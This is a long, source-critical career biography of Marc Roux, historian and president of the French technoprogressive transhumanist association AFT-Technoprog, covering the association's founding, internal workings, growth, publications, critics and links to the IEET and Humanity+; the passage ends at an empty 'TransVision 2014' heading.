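# Marc Roux, co-founder of the Association Française Transhumaniste – Technoprog: a career biography

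## Roux's own account: from Byzantine history and teaching to transhumanism

Marc Roux is a historian by training and a former teacher who co-founded the Association Française Transhumaniste – Technoprog (AFT-Technoprog), a French group that promotes a left-leaning form of transhumanism. He has been its president since 2010 and leads it from Greece. Almost everything on record about his earlier career seems to come from Roux himself, either directly or through short speaker notices printed by event organisers. The main outside account is *Malédiction des objets absents* (Dorthe, 2019), a doctoral thesis based on years of fieldwork inside the association, which Dorthe joined as a paying member in 2010.

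### Transhumanism and its left wing

Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to improve their health, lifespan and abilities beyond present biological limits. According to Dorthe, it rests on the premises that there is no reason to think human evolution has ended and that the species can now steer its evolution instead of leaving it to chance. The word is usually credited to the biologist Julian Huxley, in 1957.

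The transhumanist movement began in California in the 1970s and 1980s, among people involved in both the counterculture and early personal computing. In his 28 January talk, *Entre le désir d'améliorer l'homme et la peur de le perdre*, Roux (2017) describes a circle around the writer F. M. Esfandiary that included Max More and Natasha Vita-More. Roux thinks More's manifesto for "Extropianism", as this early current called itself, was probably the first text to bring the ideas together. The Extropians were libertarians who prized the individual and trusted science to solve any problem. Roux thinks they cared little about public health, the environment or social fairness.

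By the late 1990s the membership was changing. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce led the founding of the World Transhumanist Association, an international organisation that renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008. In 2004 Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank in the United States. (In his talk, Roux mistakenly dates the IEET to 1998 too.) In *Citizen Cyborg*, also published in 2004, Hughes developed what people now call technoprogressivism, the left-leaning current of transhumanism, which ties enhancement to democratic control, fair access and the prevention of risks. Roux calls it a transhumanism of the left.

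Roux cites internal surveys of the World Transhumanist Association, which then had some 2,000 members. More than 40% identified with technoprogressivism and around 20% with the libertarian current, the second largest. He gives neither exact dates nor response rates, so I would not rely on these proportions to measure how far the movement shifted, though the direction of the change seems clear enough.

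### A Byzantinist in the Paris suburbs

Roux wrote *Why are you Transhuman(ist)?*, a short statement, some time after 2017 for a website that collects such testimonies. In it he admits that his way into transhumanism was "a bit peculiar". He is a medieval historian and, "even stranger", a specialist in Byzantium, the eastern part of the Roman Empire, which outlived the western part by nearly a thousand years. His doctoral studies dealt with identities and with the borders between the peoples of the Balkans.

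He then left academia and taught for ten years in the suburbs of Paris. He calls himself a long-time activist in the trade union movement and in left-wing parties, but he doesn't name any union or party or mention holding office in one. Speakers Academy's *Marc Roux*, a speakers' agency profile offering him for conferences, adds that he took a science track at secondary school before turning to history, and that he was active in unions and voluntary associations during his teaching years.

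Roux then moved to Greece. His statement, which is undated, puts his time there at "more than another ten years". Roux (2022) writes in *H+ in Greece?*, a paper for a conference in Athens, that he had lived in the country for fifteen years. That puts the move at about 2007, some two years before he and others founded the association. If he taught right up to the move, he started around 1997, and his doctoral studies fall in the 1990s or earlier. These dates are inferred from two round numbers and could easily be off by a year or two.

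Greece mattered to Roux's later career mainly because it gave him time that a full teaching timetable near Paris would hardly have left him. Roux writes that he was free there to work for transhumanist thought, above all in the French-speaking world. Dorthe, who observed him from inside the association, also noted that Roux could arrange his days fairly freely, and so could answer journalists, speak at conferences and handle the administration.

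### School or university?

The sources disagree about the level at which Roux taught. In his own statement, he gives the place and number of years but not the level. Speakers Academy says he taught in secondary education. IRCAM's *Marc Roux*, a speaker's notice from the Paris institute for research in music and acoustics, describes the same ten years as "teaching in higher education". Live Forever Club's *Marc Roux*, a profile on a longevity website, also gives higher education, but it repeats IRCAM's wording and so is not independent evidence.

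Roux is much more likely to have taught at a secondary school than at a university. Dorthe, who knew Roux well by the time of the thesis, describes him as a teacher *en disponibilité* from the Éducation nationale, the French state education service. This means he was on unpaid leave from a civil service post and could ask to return to it. Tenured schoolteachers on long leave ordinarily have this status, though France also posts some tenured schoolteachers to universities. Roux's own account also suggests secondary school, because he says he left the academic world before he began teaching. He would be unlikely to describe a decade of university lecturing that way.

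Another reason to trust IRCAM's notice less on this point is that it calls Roux a "research fellow associated with" the IEET. *Affiliates*, the think tank's own page, lists him as an affiliate and introduces him as "an historian by training but passionate about bioethics". The IRCAM notice either slightly overstates his academic rank or is a loose translation from French.

Roux, Speakers Academy and IRCAM all mention his "doctoral studies", but none of them calls him a doctor or gives a university, a thesis title or the date of a defence. Roux's list of his writings includes articles for the association and the IEET, contributions to academic volumes on transhumanism and a co-written book on technoprogressivism, but nothing on Byzantium or the Balkans. People use "doctoral studies" for unfinished doctorates at least as often as for finished ones, so the evidence supports calling him a "historian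 by training" but doesn't show whether he completed the doctorate.

### From porous borders to transhumanism

Roux writes that those studies led him to transhumanism because he discovered through them that "all borders were porous, including those of humanity".

Roux gives the thought only one sentence, so some reconstruction is necessary. A historian of the medieval Balkans finds that people moved, mixed and changed allegiance, and that the boundaries between named peoples on a map depend on who drew them and when. Roux seems to have applied this idea to the human species. If the boundaries of "human" are also uncertain, then there is no fixed human nature for changes to the body or mind to violate.

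His later work suggests that he means this seriously. In the 2017 talk, Roux says the basic question of transhumanism is whether people think of the human being as having an essence or as always becoming something else. He insists that this question cuts across politics, and that a libertarian and a socialist could give the same answer. Five years later, in Athens, he told an academic audience that transhumanists want to go back from "the map to the territory", meaning that they distrust the abstract lines people draw around reality and want others to stop treating limits as taboos. Both the idea and its imagery are very close to the Balkan lesson.

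This account, though, only partly explains how someone becomes a transhumanist. Borders between peoples are largely conventions, while the border around humanity is at least partly biological, so what is true of the first need not be true of the second. Even if it is, a porous border shows only that people can cross it, not that they should. One could agree with everything Roux writes about the Balkans and the human species and still want nothing to do with enhancement. The argument removes an objection to transhumanism (that human nature is fixed and therefore off limits), but the positive case for longer lives or better memories requires other arguments.

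If Roux's doctoral studies took place in the 1990s, there is also a gap of a decade or more between the insight and 2009, the year of the first commitment he records. For much of that time there was hardly a French movement to join. By Roux's account, it began with Les Mutants, a website to which about ten people contributed anonymously between 2002 and 2008. His statement gives a reason for his turn to transhumanism but does not describe how it happened. He does not say whether he read the site or knew anyone behind it, nor does he name a first book, a first conversation, or the year he first met the word "transhumanism".

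Other members' accounts can fill some of the gap. Dorthe reports on an internal survey in which 124 people told the association how they had come to transhumanism. Most described a personal and rather solitary process, and the overwhelming majority had nobody around them to introduce them to the subject. They came to it through the web, science fiction, a happy or painful event, or an expert they heard in the media. In exchanges among members, people often conclude that they had been transhumanists for years without knowing it. One member came across the World Transhumanist Association around 2000 and joined when he found that his view of the world had a name.

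Roux tells a similar story, of an old preoccupation that he later found a name for. I think his account is sincere. But people who tell such stories interpret their past in light of where they ended up, and his doctoral years may well seem more decisive to him now than they did at the time.

Roux also thinks his background makes him an exception, since "almost no transhumanist" is a historian. He is probably right about historians, but a former teacher with a humanities degree fits in quite well among transhumanist leaders. Contrary to his suggestion that one would expect a transhumanist to come from the sciences, Dorthe found during fieldwork that the people who run transhumanist groups are mostly not scientists or engineers. The association's vice-president, Didier Cœurnelle, is a lawyer in the Belgian administration, and another of its leaders is a glassmaker. Bostrom and Pearce are philosophers.

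The porous borders do not explain why Roux chose the left wing of the movement, but his years as an activist may. In the 2017 talk he grants the most common objection to transhumanism, that it will split humanity into the enhanced and the rest. In a very unequal society, he says, a new technology will probably serve first to entrench the inequality. He replies that new technology has always served the powerful first, so the problem is not peculiar to transhumanism, and he warns against confusing the question of transhumanism with the political one. He also makes a case for long and healthy lives that one would not expect from a Californian libertarian, and that seems to reflect his background as a suburban teacher and trade unionist. He argues that the usual sequence of school, training, job and retirement gives people roughly one chance to succeed socially. With much more time in good health,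 they could go back to training and start again from zero, more than once.

Roux does not draw the connection himself, and one episode suggests caution in drawing it for him. Dorthe noticed that he signed posts on the association's blog as "Markos", and suspected a tribute to Subcomandante Marcos, the masked spokesman of Mexico's Zapatista rebels and a hero of the anti-globalisation left. The spelling also fitted Markos Botzaris, who fought in the Greek war of independence. Dorthe was fairly sure the name had some such meaning, but when asked, Roux explained that it referred to his time living in Greece.

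## Registers and fieldwork: founding and running the association

Dorthe notes that Roux was never involved with Les Mutants, the first French transhumanist group, though he regularly presents it as a forerunner of the association. Roux's dates for the group, 2002 to 2008, seem slightly off. Its manifesto is from 2001 and its farewell text, "Les Mutants An I – An VII", is from 2007, so Dorthe's dates of 2001 to 2007 are safer. Besides its ten or so contributors, the group had around 200 mailing list subscribers, according to Dorthe.

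Les Mutants kept their names secret on principle, so that readers would judge their arguments rather than their credentials. In their manifesto, they complained that the precautionary principle was suffocating everyone, and called for new species, human clones and lifespans of two centuries. In another text, they proposed to reduce the world's population through a sterilisation programme and "antinatal" allowances. Dubarry and Hornung (2008) quoted the manifesto at length in *Qui sont les transhumanistes ?*, an article explaining the movement to French readers. Anyone founding a moderate French association soon afterwards had to overcome this reputation, and Dorthe isn't surprised that the association took up none of the group's proposals.

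In his 2017 talk, Roux mentions two other circles. One was a small group formed in 2006 by people interested in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. It had ties to the Cryonics Institute in the United States, but it stayed small and was not very active. The other was the Jeunes Libéraux, a group of young free-market liberals who had been discussing transhumanism since the mid-2000s. Roux thinks they never organised around it because they quarrelled over it so badly.

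The association grew out of a Yahoo mailing list called "transhumanistes", which opened on 6 November 2007. Dorthe credits the list in particular to two men who later became the association's first secretary and first treasurer. Roux may well have joined early, but he wasn't its main initiator.

### 2009 or 2010?

Roux states that "we co-founded" the association in 2009 and that he has chaired it since 2010. Insee's *Situation au répertoire Sirene* (2025), an extract from the French statistics office's business register, lists the association as active since 8 February 2010. Dorthe treats that date as the official founding, and the steps he documents explain the difference between 2009 and 2010.

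| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 November 2007 | The public mailing list opens |
| Early 2009 | The group decides to become an association under the 1901 law |
| 10 October 2009 | A private mailing list for the board opens |
| 8 February 2010 | The founders declare the association to the prefecture of police |
| 27 February 2010 | The *Journal officiel*, the state gazette, prints the notice |
| 25 March 2010 | The association announces its official launch on its website |

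Only the second date is approximate. It comes from an email of 29 April 2010 in which Roux told Dorthe that "a little over a year" had passed since the group chose the 1901 form, the usual one for a French non-profit. People may form such an association without telling the authorities, but it has legal capacity only after they have declared it and the gazette has printed the notice. An association's founding and its legal recognition can therefore fall in different years.

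The association was almost certainly active before its legal declaration on 8 February 2010. Its board had a mailing list four months earlier, and on 27 April 2010 Roux announced that the minutes of the board's ninth meeting were ready. Nine meetings would be a lot for the eleven weeks after the declaration. If the board was already meeting monthly, as it later did, its first meeting would have been in the summer of 2009. It is therefore fair to say that Roux and the others co-founded the association in 2009, although it was legally founded in 2010. Roux's presidency also dates from 2010, because the first officers were named at the official launch.

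The first team had four founders: Roux as president, a secretary, a treasurer and one member without a stated office. Several founders who have since withdrawn fear the connection could harm their academic careers, and have pressed the association to stop using their names. Of the four, only Roux was still in the leadership when Dorthe finished the thesis. The Insee register lists a declared association with a Paris address and an identification number, still active on 2 April 2025, but no officers or members.

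### An observer in the leadership

Dorthe began a doctorate on transhumanism in 2009, shared between the universities of Lausanne and Paris I, and learned of the association from a Google alert. He joined its public list on 31 March 2010. He tried to open the minutes of the ninth meeting on the forum but did not have access, and Roux explained within hours that only paid-up members and regular forum contributors could read them. Dorthe consulted his supervisor and thought about it for more than a month. He then told Roux that he was a doctoral student, not an activist, and paid his dues, receiving membership certificate number 10.

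In February 2011 Roux asked Dorthe to join the board's private list, writing that the truly active leadership had only seven people and plenty to do. Dorthe accepted as a reader who might occasionally have an idea. From then on he attended the monthly meetings and saw nearly all the working documents, apart from some administrative files. By March 2018 he had sent 606 messages to the leadership's lists. He combined this participation with long recorded interviews and years of forum posts, drafts and emails. Roux proposed several times that he stand for election to the board, but Dorthe always declined because he wanted to keep some distance from the activists' role.

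No other researcher had such access, so there is no comparable account to check Dorthe's against. He openly acknowledges the difficulty and describes himself as part of what he was observing. One leader told him that his opinion counted in the group. He urged journalists to interview the transhumanists themselves and got some of them invited to events. Cœurnelle called him "benevolently neutral". Dorthe quotes Roux's emails with Roux's permission, and knew while writing that his subjects would read the result.

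None of this much affects the dates, procedures or message counts. It matters more for Dorthe's judgements of character, such as his praise of the group's openness to critics. Even so, he set out to criticise transhumanism, and he argues in the thesis that its activists focus on future technologies while neglecting the politics and ecology of existing ones. The period he observed is a firmer limit. He arrived after the launch, so he knows the founding from documents and later conversations, and his observations stop in 2018.

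### Presiding by email

Roux could lead the association from Greece because few of its leaders lived near each other. Members were also spread over Paris, Rennes, Brussels and Lausanne, and Dorthe calls any in-person meeting an exception or even a feat. The board met online, usually on the first Sunday of the month. A few days earlier, Roux sent out the date and agenda and invited all members. Meetings began at 8:30 p.m. and often ran past midnight.

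Meetings ran late partly because of how Roux chaired them. He was known for his formality and strong democratic sense, and he and several others wanted everyone present to give an opinion, whether on politics or on the look of the website. In early 2013 the leaders reconsidered the first sentence of the association's public description, which began "The domain of the unknown is receding". Several thought this made progress sound mechanical, and on 24 February they replaced it with a milder sentence about each year's scientific advances. One leader wanted wording that would cause no debate. Dorthe rather liked the old phrase and had to stop himself from defending it.

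Roux was also the first person newcomers met. In his exchange with Dorthe, he listed ways to help, from moral support to translating articles, and promptly asked for a write-up of a talk by the American futurist Ray Kurzweil. He looked for speakers for online lectures and wrote the annual activity report. The association also held its general meeting online every spring. Preparing for it took weeks because the leaders had to collect candidacies and find a reliable system for secret ballots. They always risked having too few members vote for the result to count.

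A surprising amount of the work was dealing with software problems. The board moved its meetings from Skype to Google Hangouts in January 2013 and returned to Skype within months. The forum had been lively in its early years, with 278 registered users and some 8,000 messages, but the leaders lost passwords and struggled to reach the person who had run it. Roux announced a new version with some optimism in April 2013. Six months later the leaders admitted that it had failed, and in November 2017 they closed the forum for good.

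The board's first email list never had more than 11 subscribers, but they exchanged 12,014 messages between October 2009 and January 2017, when it was replaced, or between four and five a day. The public list, with up to 141 subscribers, carried about 4,000 over a longer period. By this measure, most of the association's activity took place among about a dozen people. Dorthe found that three leaders, Roux, Cœurnelle and a computer scientist who goes by the name Alexandre Technoprog, wrote the most on both the public list and the members' list.

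The IEET lists Cœurnelle, the long-serving vice-president, as a founding member and co-chair of Heales, the Healthy Life Extension Society, which campaigns for longer healthy lives and meets in Brussels. Leaders other than Roux did much of the association's writing. In 2017 Alexandre and a neuroscience student known as Terence Ericson produced more than half of what it published on its website. From December 2015 the leaders took turns at a monthly newsletter. Dorthe describes Roux more as the person who kept everything going between meetings than as a chief author.

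Roux could chair the board from the Greek island where he lived, but he depended on others to hold regular gatherings in France. In June 2013 three members in Paris started "H+ Paris", a series of short talks and discussions in bars, which brought in new members and new leaders. After months of political and personal tension, one of the three left the leadership in 2015 and began a separate series of meetings. Another ran into serious personal difficulties, and the original series stopped until others revived it in the autumn of 2016.

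The association did all this with very little money. Membership cost 30 euros a year, or 15 for students, so a hundred members at the full rate would bring in 3,000 euros. Leaders who received a fee for a talk usually paid it into the common fund. The board discussed private sponsorship from 2012 onwards but put it off every time, because it feared that a sponsor would damage the association's image or influence its message.

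### How fast did it grow?

In January 2017 Roux told his audience that the association's growth over the previous three or four years had been "properly exponential". He said membership had doubled from one year to the next, from a little over ten to more than a hundred, while the number of sympathisers had grown from a hundred to a thousand.

Roux's membership figures are consistent with each other, since three doublings take twelve people to 96, but the starting point is a problem. Dorthe infers the association's size in 2010 from his own membership number, 10, and reports twice as many members in 2013 and more than 100 in 2017. Doubling every year from 20 would have given 160 members after three years and 320 after four. Growth from 20 to 100 in four years is about 50% a year, or a doubling roughly every 21 months. If the real interval was closer to three years, the rate rises to about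 70%. Roux seems to have combined the membership of 2010 with the timescale for growth from 2013.

That is still much faster growth than in the first three years, when membership rose by about a quarter annually. The pace doesn't seem to have lasted. At the end of March 2018, fourteen months after the talk, the members' mailing list had 125 subscribers. If membership had kept doubling, it would have been well above 200.

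These numbers are uncertain. Dorthe takes the 2017 total from Roux's own activity report, so it doesn't independently confirm Roux's figures, and "more than 100" could cover a fair amount of change. The mailing list is better evidence because Dorthe read off the count himself, but it may include people who had stopped paying. Roux doesn't define sympathisers. The nearest measure is the newsletter, which went from 501 addresses in 2015 to 1,152 in the report for 2017. These counts support his figure of a thousand but not a doubling every year.

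### What the association is for

The association carried its political label from the start. The notice of February 2010 gave its name as "Association Française Transhumaniste: Technoprog!". The association's statutes did not reflect that label until later.

As worded in May 2014, the association's purpose was to spread "themes and questions" about technologies that could improve and prolong the lives of individuals and of the human species, and to promote those technologies in fields ranging from science to philosophy and art. A libertarian could readily have agreed to this. Dorthe, who was neither a libertarian nor a transhumanist, felt fairly comfortable with the first aim when he joined, because he expected a doctoral thesis to raise questions about technology too.

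Members rewrote the clause at the general meeting of March 2017. It now refers to technologies that improve and prolong people's "capacities" as well as their lives, so it covers enhancement as well as longevity. The association also undertakes to promote practices and techniques as well as ideas, and affirms its technoprogressivism, which the statutes define as the will to develop a transhumanism attentive to preventing health, environmental and social risks.

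After the 2017 change, a new majority could no longer drop technoprogressivism without amending the purpose stated in the statutes. But the definition is narrower than the one Roux had given in his talk two months earlier, when he said that the association demanded a democratic transhumanism and the widest possible debate. The statutes mention neither democracy nor fair access to enhancement, unless "social risks" is meant to cover inequality. Perhaps the members could agree more easily on risks to avoid than on a programme.

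At the same meeting, the board became the "Groupe Moteur", or driving group. The new name reflected the habit of inviting unelected members to take part, although only elected members could vote on formal decisions. Everyone in the group could also now use the title of spokesperson, to give their words more weight in interviews and debates. Roux remained president but now shared the role of spokesperson with about a dozen people.

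## Publications and appearances: Roux as a public spokesperson

Roux's main publication is *TECHNOPROG, le transhumanisme au service du progrès social* (FYP, 2016), written with Cœurnelle. It covers the movement's history, controversies and excesses as well as its aims and programme. Roux and Cœurnelle survey technologies from connected implants and 3D bioprinting to robotics, and propose a technoprogressive approach to environmental, health and social problems. Their introduction ends with a call for a transhumanism whose watchword would be "becoming human".

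Independent reviews of the book are hard to find. The most detailed response seems to be *Ecologisme et transhumanisme*, a hostile essay by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble group that campaigns against new technologies. According to the essay, Roux and Cœurnelle place most transhumanists on the left, attached to a welfare system and redistributive medicine and opposed to a humanity split in two by genetic selection. The two authors also want less suffering and more pleasure, perhaps even more for other people than for themselves, and the group finds all of this syrupy.

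Its main target is moral enhancement, the idea of using drugs, genetics or brain technology to make people more compassionate. In his January 2017 talk, Roux argued for it on the grounds that the human brain has hardly changed in 200,000 years. In his view, its aggression, need to possess things and limited empathy suited Palaeolithic survival but now clash with modern values. Unless these dispositions improve, he argues, every revolution may lead back to the same problems. He admits that science has yet to show that anyone can adjust behaviour so finely.

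Pièces et main d'œuvre reply that a capitalist or bureaucratic system runs on the interests of owners, elected officials and technicians. They argue that these people act rationally and should be overthrown, not made kinder. This is a good objection, because if a firm pollutes because pollution is profitable, more empathetic managers may change very little. Somebody would also have to decide who needs the treatment. In the same talk, however, Roux insists that the new techniques leave room for education, law and political action.

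### Articles and a second book

In a January 2015 article for the association, Roux looked for common ground between transhumanism and degrowth, the movement to shrink production and consumption. As members began to publish more, they had to decide whose views a signed article represented. At Roux's suggestion, the association set up a reading committee in September 2011. About ten volunteers comment on drafts, a process openly modeled on academic peer review.

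Roux gives no titles for his contributions to academic volumes, and his 2022 Athens conference paper is probably too late to be one of them.

The second book, *Quelle réception du transhumanisme en Afrique ?* (Njoh Mouelle and Roux, 2023), is a dialogue with the Cameroonian philosopher Ebénézer Njoh Mouelle about how Africans might receive transhumanism. Its 72 pages come from exchanges the two men had between 23 May and 26 June 2023, apparently without planning a book. The bookseller Torrossa gives the subtitle as a discussion between "an African" and the president of the association, so Roux appears in it as a representative of his movement. Njoh Mouelle already knew the subject well, as Torrossa also lists a volume of lectures he gave on transhumanism and artificial intelligence from 2017 to 2022.

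### Four institutions

Roux writes that he has spoken at the National Assembly, the lower house of the French parliament, and at the European Bioethics Forum in Strasbourg. He also says he has given evidence to the national ethics committee (CCNE), which advises the government on bioethics, and to the French Commission for UNESCO. He gives no date or occasion for any of the four appearances, so the claims depend on his word. IRCAM's notice, apparently for an event in 2019, lists all of them except UNESCO, but its author probably got the information from Roux.

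The date of the Assembly appearance is the easiest to narrow down, but the sources seem to conflict. Roux's statement places it "since" a conference held in November 2017. Yet on 22 July 2016 one of the association's leaders had already listed the Assembly among its most impressive venues, beside the École Normale Supérieure and Polytechnique, and in January 2017 Roux told his audience that the association's spokespersons received invitations even from the Assembly. He may have used "since" loosely, or a colleague may have spoken there before him. Either way, Roux may not have testified to a parliamentary committee, because deputies also host outside conferences in the building.

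The hearing before the ethics committee plausibly took place during the États généraux de la bioéthique of 2018, a national consultation for which the committee heard many associations. Such a hearing would show that the committee wanted the transhumanist view on record, but not that it found the view persuasive.

The association advertised such invitations because its leaders hoped that visitors who saw well-known institutions on the website would stop suspecting it was "an obscure blog of freaks" and invite them too. The leaders also wanted a scientific committee, but the people they approached declined, and they gave up the idea for the time being.

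The Sorbonne events are better documented. Roux says he organised several symposiums there, and the association held its first public conference, titled "What is transhumanism?", in a Sorbonne annex on 17 January 2011. Jérôme Ravat, a doctoral student in philosophy, opened it by announcing that transhumanism was beginning to gain academic recognition. He also warned that the subject frightened people inside and outside universities.

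### A talk to a Protestant parish

Roux's talk of 28 January 2017 to a Protestant parish in the Auteuil district of Paris shows how he handles an audience with reason to be wary. He spends much of the talk disowning things its members may have heard about transhumanists.

Roux starts with immortality, saying that many members of the association reject the claim that humanity will defeat death for good. They argue from materialism that a conscious mind needs some physical support, and that any such support is finite. It can never take in the whole of reality, so nobody could ever be certain of living forever. Roux calls absolute immortality a religious concept and "the death of death" a slogan that works well on journalists. The argument is sound, but it rules out only certainty. It is compatible with a lifespan of several thousand years, which most listeners would already find radical.

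On cryonics, Roux reports only that the French technoprogressives are sceptical. He doubts mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mental structures to a machine, because he thinks a conscious mind on a non-biological substrate is probably very far off, and if one did emerge, it might well be a different person from the one whose mind was copied.

He is just as critical of the Singularity, the prediction that runaway progress in artificial intelligence will soon take civilisation past a point beyond which nothing can be imagined. Roux calls it a spiritual doctrine of the end times. He considers its historical foundations empty and likens its extension of Moore's law, the observation that chips keep getting denser at a steady rate, to a mantra. Yet he takes the dangers of "strong" AI seriously, and credits Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with providing the arguments that Stephen Hawking,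 Elon Musk and Bill Gates took up in 2015. These positions are compatible, since a machine could be dangerous whether or not its arrival followed a predictable curve. Roux expressed these views in early 2017, before large language models changed the debate.

After these concessions, Roux sets out his hopes, first for longer healthy lives, then for new senses, new ways of experiencing the body and contact with other forms of intelligence. His position is far from that of the Les Mutants manifesto, as he accepts a precautionary principle, "reasonably applied", and wants companies to test new products far more thoroughly before selling them.

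The talk is hardest to defend on inequality. Roux presents biotechnology as a way to free people from natural inequalities, because physical and cognitive differences at birth contribute to social ones. But if the rich get the treatments first, as he concedes is likely, the treatments could widen the gaps he wants to close. His hope therefore depends on public funding and fair access as well as on the technology.

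### The T-word and the slogan

Although Roux was eager to reassure his audiences, he kept the word "transhumanist", which activists call the "T-word", as if it were an obscenity. In November 2015 he told other members that the founders had come very close to naming their group the Association Française Technoprogressiste. The double name they settled on lets members stress whichever half suits the occasion.

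The leaders kept returning to the question. In 2012 one of them wrote that dropping the word meant shooting themselves in the foot, while keeping it meant putting a target on their foreheads. After another long debate, they removed only the exclamation mark from "Technoprog!" because the mark had seemed too triumphant.

In an email to the other leaders on 20 May 2016, which Dorthe quotes at length, Roux argued for keeping the word "transhumanist". He conceded that it had a bad name in continental Europe and a worse one in France, but said that someone had to embody it. Even people such as Laurent Alexandre, a doctor and entrepreneur who is by far the best-known French commentator on the subject and refuses the label, needed actual transhumanists to exist, he argued, if only as scapegoats. The association could then use every invitation to correct the caricature. Roux thought this work was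 starting to succeed, because the press had regularly used the word in a neutral or even favourable way for two or three years. He offered no count of articles, and the subject's growing fame could explain some of the change.

Choosing a slogan in the spring of 2017 was harder. The association wanted one for the March for Science in Paris on 22 April, and a member near Grenoble needed a short message for lobbying businesses and universities. Roux began with three mottos already in use: "Growing old in full youth", "Another transhumanism is possible" and "Transhumanism is a humanism". The Grenoble member proposed "For a chosen transhumanism". Cœurnelle thought this suggested free-market liberalism and asked to add *solidaire* ("based on solidarity"), and Roux backed him. Another member objected that the association should not interfere in people's private lives. Roux then warmed to "Together,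 let's improve humanity", which implied solidarity without naming it.

By then the list had grown to 21 candidates. "For a transhumanism of solidarity" won the first vote on 19 April, but only eight people had taken part, and several leaders who had missed the deadline asked to vote late. The association held a second ballot among the top five, in which 36% of paying members voted, a little under forty people. On 25 May the organiser announced that *Être humain, demain* ("Being human, tomorrow") had won. Some wanted to add "plus", to echo the movement's abbreviation "H+". The leaders discussed this for much of their meeting on 4 June, then adopted the slogan unchanged.

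The slogan is close to the "becoming human" of Roux and Cœurnelle's book. It leaves out technology, solidarity and the word Roux had defended a year earlier. The process set off one of the worst crises in the association's history. Some members wanted a clearer political line, while others thought the group was already too far to the left or should be neutral.

### The charge of disguise

*Transhumanisme et cannibalisme*, an essay from about 2016 by Pièces et main d'œuvre, one of the association's harshest critics, treats mild language of this kind as a trick. It accuses part of the movement of advancing behind a mask, and uses Roux as its first example. In an October 2013 IEET article, he had described "chosen evolution" as continuing something that began at least as early as the Renaissance, and transhumanism as "less a break than a continuity". The group replies that one could equally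 call the car a continuation of the ox-cart and so ignore the oil wars, the pollution and the remade landscapes. It adds that promoters of the same technologies talk of nothing but "disruption" when they want investors.

The essay also quotes a bolder passage from the same article, in which Roux imagines conscious thought becoming its own product and largely escaping the fragility of biological life. The quotation omits some words, so the full passage may be less bold, but the quoted text contrasts with the doubts about uploading that he expressed to the parish three years later.

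In its essay on ecology, Pièces et main d'œuvre extends the charge to left-wing and green transhumanists, arguing that they make a dangerous cause respectable. It reports that Roux once belonged to the Alternative rouge et verte, a small left-wing green party of the 1990s. If so, this is one of the parties he leaves unnamed in his own account, and it suggests that his ecological concerns predate his transhumanism. Such criticism had practical effects. In 2016, after protests, the large ecological fair Primevère withdrew its invitation to Cœurnelle to speak.

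Roux does not address the Grenoble group in either the talk or the email, so his answer has to be inferred from his other remarks. He says in the talk that Google's leaders, the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey and Laurent Alexandre strategically avoid the word "transhumanism", which is the same tactic that the group denounces. His association uses the word and accepts the hostility that comes with it. He also blames some of the alarm on translation, saying that American transhumanists use "posthuman" to mean a greatly enhanced human being, whereas many French critics take it to mean something that comes after humanity and must be inhuman.

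The charge of hiding is therefore weak against Roux himself. He uses the contested word, and he spoke openly to a church audience about cyborg bodies and altered moral dispositions. His private messages match his public statements. When a commercial television channel approached the association in September 2014, he warned the other leaders that it might want enthusiasm for products and be disappointed by their criticism. He still wanted to accept and offer a "rational critical analysis".

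The complaint about continuity is stronger. Roux calls technoprogressive transhumanism an extension of humanism, but redesigning the brain's capacity for aggression would be a very large step beyond education or medicine, even if the idea grew out of humanism. The association's publicity also deserves some of the suspicion. In June 2017 it reported on a mock trial of transhumanism under a headline saying the public unanimously sided with the transhumanists. Pièces et main d'œuvre point out that the trial never addressed whether merging humans with machines was a good idea. The defendants were fictional "bio-conservatives" who had hacked electronic corneas and blinded the people wearing them.

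## International ties and present activity

Roux had ties abroad before the association legally existed. In June 2009, the IEET published his interview with James Hughes about "democratic transhumanism". Hughes told him that the label was already out of date because people had moved on to the "much more elegant" word "technoprogressive". The founders declared the association to the prefecture the following February, with a shortened form of that word in its name.

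Roux and Hughes discussed several subjects that Roux returned to later. Roux asked how the new technologies could reduce inequality. Hughes replied that they only change the terrain of the struggle and make victory neither more nor less certain, so societies would also need universal healthcare, technology transfer and subsidised access. This reply was more cautious than the hopes for biotechnology that Roux expressed in Auteuil in 2017. Hughes also suggested that people might be encouraged to root out their own racism and desire to dominate, now that researchers were finding the sources of those drives in the brain. Roux later made a very similar case for moral enhancement.

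Roux asked whether any democratic procedure could guarantee that marketers would not use the technologies to control what people buy, a question that seems to reflect his trade unionism. Hughes would ban the worst practices, such as advertising aimed directly at children, but otherwise relied on teaching children to be critical consumers. Roux didn't press him on this or any other answer, and his questions read like a list sent in advance. The interview therefore shows that the two men were in contact by mid-2009, but not that they were working together by then.

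### What an IEET affiliate is

The IEET created its Affiliate Scholars programme in July 2010 to build closer relations with "scholars whose work we admire and would like to promote". Roux was not among the first six members, who included two doctoral students, a scientific writer and the head of a health consultancy. IRCAM described him as an associate in its notice for the 2019 event, so he joined between 2010 and 2019.

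Despite its name, the programme was always open to non-academics. *New Affiliate Scholars* (Messerly, 2014) reports that the IEET appointed one philosopher and one "activist", the British technoprogressive Amon Twyman, in November 2014. In 2015 the IEET gave the title to four of its own writers, including a sociology professor at Warwick and a podcast host. These announcements mention no salary, research project or teaching. The title seems to recognise people who write for the think tank or share its aims, and Roux fits that description well.

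Critics have picked out Roux's remarks on education, as well as those on "chosen evolution", in his articles for the IEET. He wrote that scientific training should be one of the main pillars of the future, and that it was no longer enough to teach "a past world" through history, literature or the history of philosophy. This is a surprising view for a Byzantinist and former teacher, though he calls those subjects insufficient, not useless. He was himself trained in them and later felt the need for something else.

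### A chapter mostly on paper

Humanity+ listed the association as its French chapter, one of 58 chapters it claimed in 2017. But the association's leaders were trying to distinguish themselves from Humanity+, and being on the list didn't mean much. It included a Brussels Transhumanist Association that Cœurnelle, himself a Belgian, had never heard of. José Luis Cordeiro, a Humanity+ director who boasted of having founded many of the chapters, admitted that Cœurnelle was one of the few people who answered when he emailed them.

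Humanity+ was also much smaller than it looked. In May 2017 it advertised 6,000 members in more than 100 countries, including people who only received its newsletter. When it had to count its paid-up members for a board election in autumn 2018, there were 146. The French association, supposedly its local branch, was nearly as large, with 125 subscribers to its members' mailing list in spring 2018.

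Cœurnelle won a seat on the Humanity+ board in that election, the only documented case of someone from the association holding office there. Roux's own tie to Humanity+ is best described as cooperation between the two organisations, mainly through the TransVision conferences.

### TransVision 2014

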